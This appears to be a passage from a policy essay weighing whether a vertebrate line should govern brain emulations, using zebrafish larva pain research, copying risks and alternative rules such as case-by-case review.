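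Research on larval pain shows how a legal line can change which animals scientists use. Lynne Sneddon was uncomfortable with the growing use of adult fish in pain research and looked for an alternative, according to the University of Liverpool's *An alternative pain research model?* (2017). After testing five-day-old larvae, Lopez-Luna and colleagues recommended them as "a direct replacement of a protected adult vertebrate". Sneddon told Doughman (2017) in an interview that because European law did not protect zebrafish of that age, "one can consider them as a replacement". The interview's title, *Zebrafish Larvae Feel Pain*, goes further than the experiment did.

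Using larvae was not an attempt to evade the rules. British guidance on humane research asks scientists to replace animals where they can. Lopez-Luna and colleagues define replacement as avoiding the use of animals that the law protects, so moving from adults to unprotected larvae counts as progress whatever the larvae feel. Their fish were five days old, which is the usual legal boundary.

Replacing adult fish with larvae may not have reduced suffering. The study's two experiments used roughly 7,200 larvae, and the team killed them afterwards. In the earlier invented estimates for someone who doubts midbrain theories, there is a 26% chance that adult fish feel pain and a 16% chance that larvae do. If an adult and a larva would suffer equally, replacing one adult with two larvae raises the expected number of animals in pain from 0.26 to 0.32. Researchers use larvae partly because they allow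 large samples, so they are unlikely to replace each adult with only one larva.

A vertebrate line for emulations would create the same incentive. Modellers would switch to emulating flies, brains with a region missing, or larvae young enough to be exempt, and could describe each as the responsible choice.

### The case for the line

The best practical argument for a vertebrate line is that people can apply it without first agreeing on a theory of consciousness. Nobody disputes that a zebrafish has a backbone. A team planning a five-year project would know at the start whether it needed permission, and a regulator with no training in neuroscience could check. People would still argue about what counts as an emulation and how to classify a model that mixed fish wiring with measurements from flies, but these questions are narrower than whether a program can suffer.

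Precaution provides a moral argument. Let p be the chance that an emulation can suffer, H the harm done if it can, and B the benefit of running it. Someone who simply weighs expected harm against benefit should oppose running the emulation when

p × H > B

If p is 6%, the figure invented earlier, the harm would have to be at least 17 times the benefit to justify a ban. That condition is hard to meet for one virtual fish in a harmless scene, so the case for banning a single careful experiment is weak.

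An emulated larva should run on an ordinary graphics card, so a data centre with 10,000 such cards could run 10,000 copies. Any harm would grow with every copy, while the benefit would grow much more slowly, because the thousandth run of an experiment rarely teaches as much as the first. The copies are identical, so there is a 6% chance that all 10,000 can suffer, rather than a near-certainty that 600 can. The Liverpool team had to breed and house its 7,200 larvae, but someone with the emulation file could start as many copies in minutes and restart them after each experiment.

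If a laboratory published a working emulation and a government later decided it was sentient, the government could do little about the copies on other people's computers. This is a good reason to have some rule in place before the first release, and lawmakers could write one now that draws the line at vertebrates.

The argument from copying does not support a line at vertebrates in particular, though, because an emulated fly would be just as easy to duplicate. If large numbers are the danger, a limit on copies would address it more directly and still allow a single supervised emulation.

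### The case against the line

The fly is the most awkward case for defenders of the line. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons, the same as Janelia's count for the larval zebrafish, and it does more than the larva. Zanichelli and colleagues report that software has distinguished over 100 behavioural states in adult flies. Flies court, fight, and remember the results of earlier fights, and even genetically identical flies keep individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left, for days. None of this shows that flies feel anything, and most of it would fail the test that Mason and Lavery applied to fish. But a lawmaker who judged by behaviour or brain size would have no reason to block an emulation of the larva and allow one of the fly.

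Ancestry is the best reason to treat zebrafish larvae differently from insects. Humans are the only animals that can say what they feel, and a larva's brain shares its basic plan with the human brain. The vertebrate line is in roughly the right place if feeling arises in the midbrain. It is too low if feeling needs a mature forebrain, and too high if feeling depends on some pattern of processing that insects share. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness puts fish and insects in the same category, that of animals with a realistic possibility of conscious experience.

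The line would also not cover the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, which is closer to an emulation than any fish model. A rule meant to prevent artificial suffering would therefore exempt the most advanced candidate, and might have no effect until someone finished a model of the larval zebrafish.

Sceptics about fish pain object to the line for the opposite reason. In a 2024 paper with 20 signatories, Diggles, Brian Key, James Rose and their colleagues call for validated criteria for the welfare laws that several jurisdictions have recently extended to fish and aquatic invertebrates. They were writing about animals, but the objection applies with more force to software, because a ban on fish emulations relies on uncertain evidence about adult fish, weaker evidence about larvae, and an unsettled theory about whether a program can feel.

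The demand for strong evidence is a sound warning against overconfidence, but waiting for that evidence could mean never acting, because nobody has a validated measure of feeling for any creature that cannot report it. The demand makes most sense when a rule would be burdensome. It is therefore a strong objection to a data rule, which would stop work that has almost no chance of causing suffering, but a weaker one to requiring permission before running a complete emulation.

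A ban on emulation in one country could also move the work elsewhere, perhaps to places with no rules on how to treat the resulting emulation. Laboratories in many countries can request the Fish Fire&Wire data, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe a separate project at the Chinese Academy of Sciences to map the larval brain.

### Other places to draw the line

| Rule | Emulated fly | Emulated larval zebrafish | Emulated mouse | Main weakness |
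|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | allowed | allowed | blocked | a fish emulation that could suffer would be legal |
| Vertebrates | allowed | blocked | blocked | separates fly from larva on thin evidence |
| Vertebrates, cephalopods and decapods | allowed | blocked | blocked | same results for every species now close to emulation |
| Case-by-case review | depends | depends | depends | slower, and relies on the reviewers' judgement |

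A line at mammals would allow the whole detail-first strategy until it reached the mouse. It would also reflect the much stronger evidence for feeling in mammals than in fish, which a vertebrate line does not. Janelia is giving up rodents for scientific reasons, but many people would also see the change as an improvement in welfare, and a rule that put mice and fish in the same category could not encourage it.

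The line wrongly leaves out birds, for which the New York Declaration finds the same strong support for consciousness as for mammals. Adding them would hardly restrict researchers, because no bird brain is close to being emulated. More seriously, the line would permit unlimited emulated copies of an adult *Danionella*, a fish with a realistic possibility of sentience. Anyone who thinks midbrain theories of consciousness are probably right should reject the line.

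Extending the vertebrate line to cephalopods and decapods would bring it closer to the evidence and to the UK's 2022 Act. Few people who accept that fish may feel pain would deny that octopuses may too. The change would have little practical effect for now. Zanichelli and colleagues list *Danionella*, bees, ants, cockroaches, rats, marmosets and macaques as other species their survey could have included, but no octopus or crab. The extended line would still allow emulations of flies, bees and ants. It would mainly commit lawmakers to the principle that evidence of sentience matters more than ancestry, which would soon require them to consider insects.

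Case-by-case review would apply the principle directly. Reviewers could ask which brain regions a model includes, whether it has the circuits that respond to harm, how closely its activity matches the animal's, and how many copies the team wants to run. They could then approve the project with conditions. For example, a laboratory might be allowed to run ten copies of an emulated larva in visual scenes, but not to stimulate the neurons that respond to injury or to publish the complete file. British law already licenses experiments on living fish project by project instead of banning them all.

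Very few brain emulations would need such review, so the usual complaint that it takes too long and needs too many experts applies less here. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Reviewers could ignore any model below the minimal standard, unless a team seemed to have left out a few neurons to stay below it. The rule could apply to any animal, in which case the fly model would be reviewed first.

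Disagreement among the reviewers would be harder to manage, since their verdicts would depend on which theory of consciousness they favoured. Appointing people with different views and publishing their reasons would help, but similar models might still receive different decisions. If lawmakers found that unacceptable, they could keep the vertebrate line as a trigger for review and add the fly to it by name. If the line is slightly misplaced, a review trigger creates some paperwork, whereas a ban either stops harmless research or permits the suffering it was meant to prevent.
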